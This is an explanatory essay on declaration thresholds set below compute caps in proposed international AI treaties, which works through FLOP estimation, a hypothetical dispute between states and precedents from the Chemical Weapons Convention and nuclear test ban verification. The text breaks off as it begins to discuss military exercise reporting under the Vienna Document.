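# Requiring AI training runs to be declared well below a compute cap

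## What a reporting line below a ban is for

A declaration threshold is a level, set below a ban, above which an activity must be reported. Proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence often ban training a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The declaration threshold is a smaller amount. Developers could still legally train models with an amount between the two, but they would have to report it. Chemical weapons law, nuclear test limits and merger control already use thresholds of this kind. No treaty yet caps the computation used in AI training, so for AI these thresholds exist only in draft agreements and, in a weaker form, in laws that require developers to report large runs without banning any.

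A reporting line below a ban is mainly useful in disputes over runs close to the limit. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs). One member state trains a model on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 25 days and puts the total at 8.5 × 10^23, which is legal. A rival government has learned from an informant how many chips were in the building and how long they ran. It puts the total at 1.07 × 10^24 and alleges a breach. The two governments agree on the chips and the dates but not on how fast the chips ran. The first reports 40% of top speed, the second assumes 50%, and anything above about 47% would break the cap. The accused state has logs that would settle the matter, but it wrote and kept them itself and hands them over only after learning which figure would clear it, and nobody outside has a record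 from before the run to check them against.

Existing reporting laws have the same gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the EU and the US, and finds that all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or confirm that developers disclosed every relevant run.

The worry is about what a model can do, but nobody can reliably tell that until the model exists. Developers can estimate computation before training starts, so the rules count computation instead. Training compute only loosely tracks what a model can do, though. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favour compute thresholds but call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that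 answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that spends more computation on each answer.

### The lines and their names

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call their numbers best guesses, but the numbers make the terms concrete.

Their draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. This includes the initial training on a large body of data and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not prompting, which changes no parameters. FLOP measures the total computation in a run, while the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise measures speed.

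- The compute cap is the number of FLOP above which the treaty prohibits a training run: 10^24 in this draft.
- The declaration threshold is the lower number above which a party must declare the run: 10^22.
- The declaration band is the range between them, where a party may train but must declare.
- The width of the band is the cap divided by the declaration threshold, so here it is 100.
- An inspection threshold is the line above which a declared activity is open to routine inspection.

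The inspection threshold may be higher than the declaration threshold or the same, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, which puts inspectors at the site of every declared run. For one group of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a plant must declare itself above 1 tonne a year, while routine inspection begins above 10 tonnes. The treaty body is the organisation that receives and checks the declarations.

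### Estimating the size of a run

Both governments in the imagined dispute used the same formula, which starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, which the manufacturer publishes. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak that the run achieves. For 1,000 chips running for 2.16 million seconds, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, N × L × H is 2.14 × 10^24. C is then 8.5 × 10^23 at 40% utilisation and 1.07 × 10^24 at 50%.

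An outsider may be able to determine N, L and H, but utilisation is much harder to see and varies a lot. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a range of 20% to 60% for language models. Over that range, the same chips running for the same 25 days could perform from 4.3 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other standard formula starts from the design of the model:

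C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to run the token forward through the model, and about four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits dense language models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, P must count only the active ones. If the disputed model had 20 billion parameters and trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, this method also gives 8.5 × 10^23.

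Erben and colleagues tested the shortcut on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The two methods agree less closely with each other. Their results are usually close, but can differ by up to a factor of two when an estimator has to guess some of the inputs. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) gives both formulas to companies that must report under the EU's AI Act, and accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Errors of that size hardly matter for a run at a hundredth of the cap, but they can determine whether a run at 80% of the cap looks legal, even before the parties argue about which computations belong in the total.

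The two methods are valuable together because they draw on different records, cluster logs for one and the model's design and dataset size for the other. Both also work for a run that is still being planned. Before training starts, a developer already has everything the design formula needs, and the hardware formula needs only a forecast of utilisation.

### Four jobs for the lower line

The most direct purpose of a reporting line is to put evidence on record before a dispute begins. Had the state with the 1,000 chips filed a declaration in advance, the treaty body would already hold its figures for chips, days, expected utilisation, parameters and tokens. Scher and colleagues' draft would require much more, including all the training code and data. A party can lie in its declaration, but it has to do so before it knows what a rival will find, and the lie has to fit whatever turns up later,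 from electricity records to the finished model. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention use declarations in the same way, and one of their stated aims is to check that production levels are consistent with what the plant declared. However, Erben and colleagues point out that comparing a developer's own figures with one another cannot expose a carefully consistent fraud. To detect that, the authority or someone it trusts needs access to the hardware.

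A lower line also gives the treaty body time to react, though how much depends heavily on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest group of chips their draft leaves unmonitored, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 (they assume 50% utilisation and a fast, low-precision number format). At that pace, even a report filed on the day the run crossed the lower line would leave almost two years to react. The 1,000 chips in the example, at 40% utilisation, cross the lower line after seven hours and the cap after 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size that xAI reached in Memphis in July 2024, would cross the cap after seven hours.

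So a duty to report once a run has passed the declaration threshold would be close to useless against the largest clusters. The duty has to depend on the run's planned size. Scher and colleagues base it on planned size and require the report before the run begins. That seems reasonable to ask of developers, because Erben and colleagues estimate, from limited public information, that a developer knows a run's size with enough certainty one to three weeks before the main training starts. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for the plants just mentioned. They must declare the coming year's activity in advance, and any later additions at least five days before those begin.

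Under a cap alone, a government that discovers an undeclared run has to show that it exceeded 10^24 FLOP, which reopens the argument about utilisation. With a declaration threshold at 10^22 FLOP, the government only has to show that the run passed a hundredth of that amount and was not declared. Failing to declare a run above the threshold is a breach even if the run stayed under the cap. To stay below 10^22 FLOP, the 1,000 chips would have had to run at less than half a percent of peak speed for their 25 days, which is not believable for a serious training run. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, AI development that breaks the training limits and lacks the treaty body's authorisation is also presumed to have been aimed at creating superintelligence.

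Making it a breach not to declare a run reduces what an accuser has to prove once the run is found, but does little to help anyone find it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as the relevant facilities get smaller, monitoring known sites and tracking new chips will keep working, but searching for hidden sites will fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. The imagined run used a tenth of that number, so the rival would have needed its informant.

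Undisputed declarations are also useful because they show the treaty body what normal activity looks like. A body that had seen several hundred declared runs on H100s would know whether 40% utilisation is ordinary or suspiciously low. It could also notice when a model performs unusually well for its declared compute, which Erben and colleagues propose as a trigger for investigation.

Scher and colleagues also want this view of mid-sized runs because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. A treaty body that watches the band can see this happening and adjust its thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion piece to the draft, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued,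 in a little over four years a run at the declaration threshold would produce what a run at the cap, 100 times larger, produced when the treaty began. The draft restricts AI research to slow the trend, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that researchers could still develop new methods under such a regime. A body that looked only at runs near the cap would probably learn of these late.

### How it differs from a tolerance and a licence

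A tolerance forgives small excesses over a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons, because weapon designers could not predict a test's yield exactly. A 1976 memorandum by President Ford's national security adviser, Scowcroft, in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, restates the terms. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The size of a slight breach was deliberately left undefined, and the American ambassador had instructions not to commit to a figure. The memorandum also confirms that the United States would continue testing at design yields up to 150 kilotons. With a tolerance, a party can aim right at the limit and treat an occasional overshoot as an accident.

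A declaration threshold adds an obligation below the cap and leaves the cap itself unchanged. A run of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP is illegal with or without it, and a run of 9 × 10^23, which would otherwise be legal, becomes illegal if the party fails to declare it. (The Commission's 30% figure also leaves its threshold unchanged, because it concerns how accurate an estimate must be.) A treaty could sensibly contain both a declaration threshold and a tolerance for unintended excesses. Applying the tolerance raises the question of what the party intended, and a declaration made before the run, with a plan for 8.5 × 10^23, is fairly good evidence of that.

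A licence requires permission, whereas a party under a pure duty to declare may begin once it has filed its declaration, though the treaty body can ask questions and perhaps send inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats the plants described above this way. Scher and colleagues' draft combines the two by requiring a party to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom may refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four included approval before training.

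Whether the treaty body approves training runs or only receives declarations affects later disputes. If it only receives declarations, it can challenge a run afterwards without contradicting an earlier approval. If its inspectors have approved the run, the accused party can answer that it did what they allowed, and the dispute shifts to whether the run stayed within the approved plan. Approval is also far more work for the treaty body, which has to judge each run before it starts and take the blame for delays. But it allows the body to stop a dangerous run, while a declaration alone only gives it advance notice.

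## Separate lines for declaration and inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has applied separate thresholds for declaration and inspection to the chemical industry since 1997. Its 193 member states send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared plants. A treaty body for AI training could copy much of this routine, but the Convention mostly bans a purpose, and only one small part of it works like a compute cap.

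### The chemicals and their thresholds

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers a large class of unlisted chemicals. Most of the examples here come from the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*.

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons, or easily could, and have few peaceful uses. It includes nerve agents and ricin.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses. Part A lists toxic chemicals, including BZ, which has a stricter threshold and an asterisk to mark it. Part B lists precursors, the ingredients of weapons. One is thiodiglycol, which goes into mustard gas and also into water-based inks.
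- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in very large amounts, such as phosgene, a former weapon that manufacturers now need for plastics.
- Discrete organic chemicals are nearly all other carbon compounds. Most are harmless, but a plant that makes them may have equipment that could also make weapons. The rules are tighter for compounds with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

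The table gives annual amounts from the Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The declaration figures for chemicals outside Schedule 1 also appear in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a guide for the officials who fill in the forms.

| Chemical | Declare above | Routine inspection above | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, outside a country's main facility | 100 g | 100 g | 1 |
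| Schedule 2A, with asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | 10 |
| Schedule 2A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 10 |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 10 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 6.7 |
| Discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| The same, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 6.7 |

Inspection thresholds are generally 10 times the declaration thresholds only for Schedule 2 chemicals. The UK government gives this ratio for Schedule 2 alone in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), but India's National Authority, in *Thresholds*, tells companies that the ratio is "generally 10 times" without limiting it to Schedule 2.

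The annex doesn't explain the ratios, but they make some sense. Few places make Schedule 1 chemicals and all of them matter, so inspectors can visit every declared one. Many more plants handle small amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals. Setting the inspection line above the declaration line lets the OPCW know about those plants without having to visit them.

The activities that count also differ. A government must declare a plant that produced, processed or consumed a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the past three years, or is expected to in the next year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts, either in the past year or expected in the next. For discrete organic chemicals, only production in the past year counts.

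### What counts toward a threshold

Only the chemical itself counts, not the water or solvent it is dissolved in. In one of the OPCW's worked examples, a site consumes 12 tonnes of a 65% solution of a Schedule 2B chemical, so the correct figure to declare is 7.80 tonnes. Counting the whole solution would have put the site above the 10-tonne inspection threshold. The government still has to declare a site at 7.80 tonnes, but the OPCW has no right to a routine inspection unless the site passed 10 tonnes in either of the two previous years or expects to in the following year.

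Governments need not declare mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical, or with 1% or less of a Schedule 2A chemical. A mixture with between 1% and 10% of a Schedule 2A chemical is also exempt if the annual amount stays below the inspection threshold. The idea is that a chemical poses little risk if it is hard to recover from the mixture. But a fixed percentage can exempt a site that handles more of a chemical than one that must be declared. A site that consumes 100 tonnes of a 30% solution of a Schedule 2B chemical handles 30 tonnes of the chemical and need not be declared, while a site that consumes 4 tonnes of a 31% solution handles 1.24 tonnes and must be. A company cannot avoid declaration by diluting its own stock, at least for Schedule 2 chemicals, because dilution counts as processing.

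Member states agreed on the 30% rule in 2000 and the current rule for Schedule 2A in 2009, twelve years after the treaty took effect. This delay seems a good reason to settle the counting rules of a compute treaty before it takes effect.

The Convention also distinguishes a plant, roughly one building or production area, from a plant site, which is all the plants in one place under one operational control. Under its *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, the 200-tonne declaration threshold for discrete organic chemicals applies to the whole site, and the total can depend on how production is divided among its plants. If one plant makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate and the plant next door turns it into 100 tonnes of product, both amounts count, and the government must declare the site because the total is 220 tonnes. If both steps took place in a single plant, only the final 100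 tonnes would count, and the site would not have to be declared.

For Schedule 2 chemicals, a site is declarable if it has "one or more plants" that exceeded the threshold. The treaty text does not specify whether two plants at 0.6 tonnes each count together as a declarable 1.2 tonnes.

### One plant through a year

A British ink maker that expects to consume 14 tonnes of thiodiglycol next year, for example, would report this to the UK's national authority, the government office that runs the Convention in the UK, and not directly to the OPCW. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the office deals with about 350 organisations a year and has legal powers to demand the information.

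By the start of November, 60 days before the year begins, the government must send the OPCW the anticipated amount, the plant's location, its main activities and purposes, and the periods when it will use the chemical, preferably to within three months. If the company later plans to use 18 tonnes, the five-day deadline for additions applies. Governments often miss this deadline, and in many cases the OPCW learns of the change only from the next annual report or during an inspection. By 31 March after the year ends, the government declares how much the plant actually consumed.

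The plant becomes open to routine inspection at 14 tonnes. A newly declared plant gets its first inspection within a year, when inspectors judge its risk by the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts in storage, and how easily someone could convert the equipment to make weapons. After that, the OPCW inspects at most twice a year, on dates the company cannot predict. The UK National Authority says in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the OPCW uses an algorithm that takes account of the plant's declared data and the date of its last inspection. British Schedule 2 sites have had a visit every three to four years on average.

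The ink maker gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspection can last 96 hours. Two to four inspectors usually come, escorted by British officials. The company begins with a briefing, because governments do not declare manufacturing processes and the inspectors know little about how the plant works. The inspectors then compare the declared tonnage with the plant's records. They can follow the chemical from the delivery area through the feed lines to the reaction vessels and storage tanks, and can take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. They also want to know whether any thiodiglycol has gone somewhere other than into ink.

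Suppose the government declared 14 tonnes and the records show 15.2. If the difference is a mistake, the government sends a corrected page with the inspection's code on it, and the OPCW closes the file. The OPCW can also query a declaration without visiting. Member states have urged one another to reply to such queries within 90 days, but this deadline is not binding. The procedure is stricter when an error or a gap prevents the OPCW from working out whether a plant is open to inspection. The OPCW then sends a reminder after 60 days. After 90 days without a reply, it informs the Executive Council, a committee of member states, so a government cannot keep a plant away from inspectors without being noticed by leaving part of a declaration blank.

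The OPCW has another check that does not depend on one government's honesty. Importing and exporting states both declare their trade in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, so a large shipment should appear in both declarations. The two figures often differ, and many of the differences have innocent causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January.

When a government sends nothing about a plant it used to declare, the plant may have dropped below the threshold, or an official may have forgotten it. For plants that make discrete organic chemicals, the OPCW assumes that no update means no change, so its inspectors sometimes arrived at plants that no longer needed declaring. In 2008 it asked governments to send a complete new list every year. They now do so for about 99% of these plants, and wasted inspections have fallen. A compute treaty would face the same ambiguity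 with a developer that declared three runs last year and none this year. Requiring an explicit "no runs" declaration would be an easy way to resolve it.

### How well the system runs

Governments often file their declarations late. Of the 90 states that declared activities for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium missed it by a day and Kuwait by a year. Lateness matters less for declarations of planned activities because they are due so early. Three of the 24 states with Schedule 1 plans for 2026 filed late, but the deadline was 90 days before the year began, and all three had filed by early November. An AI developer that knows the size of a run only one to three weeks ahead cannot give the treaty body that much room for late filing.

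Governments have declared thousands of plant sites, and most of them are open to inspection. In its annual report for 2024, OPCW (2025) counts 200 industry inspections:

| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector-days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Discrete organic chemicals | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |

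One complaint is that these inspections are badly matched to risk. More than two-thirds went to sites in the class for unlisted chemicals, most of which are harmless. The usual justification is what the equipment at these sites could make. There are also far more of these sites, so each one is rarely inspected. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, an average of 77 British organisations a year declared discrete organic chemicals from 2016 to 2025, and the OPCW carried out 40 inspections among them in total. That is about one inspection per organisation every 19 years. Britain's only declared Schedule 1 facility was inspected every second year.

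The complaint is stronger when applied to how the OPCW must spread its inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, software picks sites at random, with weight given to even geographical spread and the features of each site. Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemical sites also share a limit per country of three inspections a year plus 5% of the country's declared sites of both types, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such sites can therefore receive four inspections, covering a fifth of them, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, covering 2%. The limit seems to constrain inspections in practice. Britain had 70 declarations in these two classes in 2024, which would allow six inspections if each came from one site, and it received six.

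So the OPCW cannot concentrate on the countries with the most plants, even if it thinks the risk is greatest there. The best argument for this limit is probably political. The UK National Authority describes inspections as a way to build confidence that "each and every State Party" is complying, and that requires visits everywhere. States may also accept inspectors more readily when their neighbours have to accept them too. A compute treaty could not spread inspections as evenly, because the largest clusters are in a handful of countries and inspectors would have to spend most of their time there.

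Some states want more inspections. India (2025) asked the OPCW to return to 241 a year, the level before the COVID-19 pandemic. The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. A member state can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere else at 12 hours' notice. No state has ever done so, according to the UK National Authority, even though the OPCW has spent years trying to fill the gaps in Syria's declarations.

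### A ban on purposes and one ceiling on quantity

Most thresholds in the Convention have no cap above them. States may make as much of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical as they like for peaceful purposes, and the declaration form for Schedule 3 has a box for more than 100,000 tonnes. The ink maker could consume 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol without breaking any rule, as long as its government declared the amount. A government that turned half a tonne into mustard gas for use as a weapon would be in breach, even though half a tonne is below the threshold for declaration.

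A dispute about a chemical plant is therefore usually about what the chemical was for, whereas a dispute about a compute cap would be about how many FLOP a run used, whatever the developer wanted the model for. This difference also makes the ratios of 10 and 6.7 poor evidence for how wide a declaration band for AI should be. They separate plants that only file declarations from plants that also receive inspectors, and a plant above both lines is still legal.

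Schedule 1 is the closest match, because it has a real ceiling. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold at most 1 tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire at most 1 tonne in a year. The permitted purposes are research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, such as testing protective equipment. The rules for production get tighter as the amounts grow:

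- A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes needs no declaration and gets no routine inspections.
- A facility that makes between 100 g and 10 kg a year for those purposes needs its government's approval. The government must declare it, and inspectors may visit. One more facility per country may make up to 10 kg for protective purposes, on the same terms.
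- Larger amounts may come only from a "single small-scale facility", one per country. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and all those above 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres together.

The ceiling is 10,000 times the declaration threshold, but that ratio is a little misleading because the ceiling applies to a whole country and the threshold to one laboratory. In theory, 10,000 laboratories making just under 100 g each could produce almost a tonne without one international declaration. Each government is responsible for keeping its national total below the ceiling. Britain does this with licences, which it issued to 11 organisations in 2025, two of them for production. The compute cap in Scher and colleagues' draft applies to each training run separately, so enforcing it doesn't require a national total, but someone has to decide where one run ends and the next begins.

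The records for Schedule 1 would be very useful in a dispute near the ceiling. Suppose a state declares that it made 850 kg in its main facility last year, and a rival alleges 1,070 kg. If the facility was new, the OPCW would have received a technical description and an equipment list 180 days before it opened. The OPCW would also have received a forecast of the year's production 90 days before the year began. Afterwards it would have figures for the amounts produced, consumed, received, shipped and left in storage. The opening stock plus production and receipts, minus consumption and shipments, must equal the closing stock. The state must also declare the precursors it used, which gives the OPCW a second way to estimate production, just as parameters and tokens do for a run's FLOP. To hide 220 kg, the state would have to falsify several linked figures and get them past inspectors and the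 site's monitoring instruments.

Even here the match with a compute cap is imperfect. Purpose still matters, because a state may hold only as much as it can justify. Holding 500 kg without a good reason is a breach, even though it is only half the one-tonne limit. Schedule 1 chemicals also have few peaceful uses, so states have little reason to approach the limit. AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to train up to a compute cap, so close cases would probably be much more common. Verification differs too. An inspector who doubts a declared stock of nerve agent can ask to weigh it, but after a training run the inspector has to work out the FLOP from the records, the hardware and the finished model.

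## Notice below a numerical limit: nuclear tests and military exercises

Foreign governments have to estimate the size of an underground nuclear explosion from the shaking it causes. In the 1980s, the United States used such estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty limit. This is the closest precedent for a dispute over a training run near a compute cap, because both governments accepted the limit but disagreed about the measurements.

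The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the yield of nuclear tests, meaning the energy the explosion releases, to 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 1988 conference paper, a 150-kiloton explosion was easy to detect and identify as nuclear, but estimating its yield had been "remarkably contentious".

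### Estimating a yield from far away

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, sets out the method. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Analysts measure the size of the waves on recordings from many stations and correct for distance, which gives a magnitude. They then turn the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions whose yields they already know. For one type of wave at the American test site in Nevada, the formula is:

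M = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)²

M is the magnitude, Y the yield in kilotons, and the logarithms are to base 10. A test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.0. If the reading is too high by 0.1, the formula gives about 204 kilotons, and a legal test looks like a clear breach. For the type of wave that analysts use most, readings from single stations typically scatter by 0.1 to 0.15, even after corrections for each station. Averaging over many stations removes much of this scatter.

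Averaging readings from different stations doesn't remove an error that shifts them all in the same direction, and the Soviet test site produced such an error. The formulas for estimating yield came from American and French explosions and worked for Nevada, where the rock deep below the site is hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield, and analysts had to subtract a correction. They had little data to check the correction against, because the Soviet Union had announced yields for only a few of its tests.

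The study expresses accuracy as a "factor of uncertainty". With a factor of 2, the true yield lies between half and double the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. The table applies this to a test that analysts estimate at exactly 150 kilotons.

| Method | Factor | 95% range (kilotons) | 50% range (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic methods in official use | 2 | 75–300 | 118–191 |
| Several newer seismic methods combined | 1.5 | 100–225 | 130–173 |
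| Seismic methods at a calibrated site, or measurement on site | 1.3 | 115–195 | 138–164 |

The two sides calibrate a site by measuring an explosion there whose yield they also know from another method. Calibration reduces the shared error, which averaging cannot do. But even the best factor in the table is at least 1.26, the factor by which the two estimates in the imagined AI dispute differ.

### The accusation against the Soviet Union

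In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Depending on the method, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. But the same methods put about as many American tests above it.

That is roughly what one would expect if both countries were testing up to the limit and staying within it. About half of all measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will come out above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if a country conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the factor of uncertainty was 2, there would be a 92% chance of measuring at least one at 225 or more. A few high readings are therefore weak evidence of cheating, and analysts have to examine the whole distribution.

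Several seismologists who examined the distribution thought the Soviet Union was complying. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusation on a failure to allow properly for the difference in geology. Sykes (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, also found that earlier estimates were generally too high. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had reached a similar conclusion, which the head of its treaty verification programme shared with a Senate committee less than two weeks before the administration sent its report.

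The administration also argued that the treaty was too hard to verify, whether or not the Soviet Union had cheated. A Defense Department official told senators that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment calls this misleading. If estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or below. The chance of estimates that low is about 1 in 1,600 for two such tests in a row and about 1 in 64,000 for three.

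These last two figures are too reassuring. The chances can be multiplied together only if the errors are independent, and according to the same study, most of the uncertainty about the Soviet site came from an error shared by all the tests. If the geological correction was too large, every Soviet test would appear smaller than it was, and a tenth test would be no more likely than the first to expose cheating. To exploit this, the Soviet Union would have needed to know that the error was in its favour, and by how much. Still, the administration had a reasonable case for calibrating the site, though its case for alleging a breach was poor.

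An outside estimate of utilisation could go wrong in the same way. If a treaty body assumes 40% for a type of cluster that really achieves 50%, it will underestimate the compute used by every run on such clusters. Measuring a few runs directly would correct the mistake, but watching more runs from outside would not.

The Office of Technology Assessment compares deciding when a reading justifies an accusation to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police don't write a ticket for a radar reading of 58.7 but do for one above 65. By that standard, it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. This leaves a country a little room to cheat by a small margin once or twice, especially given the agreed tolerance for slight breaches. But 180 kilotons isn't a safe yield to aim for, because a test of that size is as likely to produce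 a reading above 200 as one within the expected error.

Better data would have narrowed the disagreement. The treaty required the two countries to exchange geological information and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate withheld its consent, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. Without ratification, the countries did not have to exchange the data, and the uncertainty lasted for more than a decade. Even the promised data might not have been enough, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

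Meanwhile, the standard for adequate verification had become stricter. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty of about a factor of 2. By the late 1980s the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, and many people suspected this was only because a new on-site method was said to be that accurate. Negotiators of a compute treaty could avoid some of this by agreeing on an acceptable error and measuring some training runs together before the treaty depends on either.

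### Measuring a test on site

The new method was CORRTEX, a form of hydrodynamic measurement that tracks the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled parallel to the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable and shorts it out. Equipment on the surface records how quickly the shorted part grows, which shows how quickly the shock wave is expanding. Analysts calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock.

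The host country has to announce the test in advance and admit foreign staff with their equipment. CORRTEX also cannot measure a secret test, because the cable has to be in the ground before the explosion.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used two kinds of seismic wave to estimate the Soviet explosion of 14 September at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They had worked out their calibration curves before the experiment, so this was a fair test of the geological correction. They took the result as support for their earlier view that the Soviet Union had complied.

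It was only one explosion, though, and the close agreement may have been partly luck. Their seismic estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, or about 1.6 at the 95% level used in the table. Alone, it would have left a range of roughly 70 to 183 kilotons. The experiment also gave both countries practice in hosting foreign technicians, which may have mattered more than the yield estimate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with leading to the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990.

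By then the two countries had added a new Protocol with two lines below the cap. Both depend on the planned yield:

- Above 35 kilotons, the testing country had to give notice months ahead. The other country could send inspectors, who could take rock samples to check the geology.
- Above 50 kilotons, the other country could also measure the yield, with hydrodynamic equipment at the site and with seismic stations inside the testing country.

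The cap was about 4.3 times the notice line and three times the measurement line.

The 50-kiloton line roughly matches the limits of the instruments. The accuracy claimed for CORRTEX applied only above 50 kilotons, and some of the most useful seismic waves from smaller tests are hard to detect from far away. The gap between 50 and 150 kilotons was also wider than the error in distant measurements. To conduct a 160-kiloton test without foreign equipment at the site, a country would have to declare a planned yield of 50 or less. Even if distant measurements were uncertain by a factor of 2, there would be a 97.5% chance of a reading of at least 80. The country would then have to explain why the reading was so far above its declaration, whereas without the 50-kiloton line a reading of 80 would have raised no questions.

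Basing the thresholds on planned yield also made the better measurement possible. A rule that applied only after a test proved large would have come too late to drill the second hole. Similarly, if a compute treaty relies on logging equipment that both sides trust, technicians have to install it before training starts, and they can use declarations of planned size to see where it is needed.

The comparison with AI is weaker for detecting undeclared activity. Distant seismic stations could detect any Soviet test anywhere near the limit, declared or not, so a false declaration risked exposure. No comparable signal reveals a training run on 1,000 chips. The Protocol was also barely used. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, less than two months before ratification, so the United States never measured a Soviet test under the new rules.

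### Military exercises and their reporting lines

Too few tests followed the Protocol to show whether planners would have started to favour yields of 49 kilotons. Military exercises in Europe provide a longer record of how governments behave around reporting lines. The rules are in the Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States and nearly all European countries. It uses three main troop numbers:

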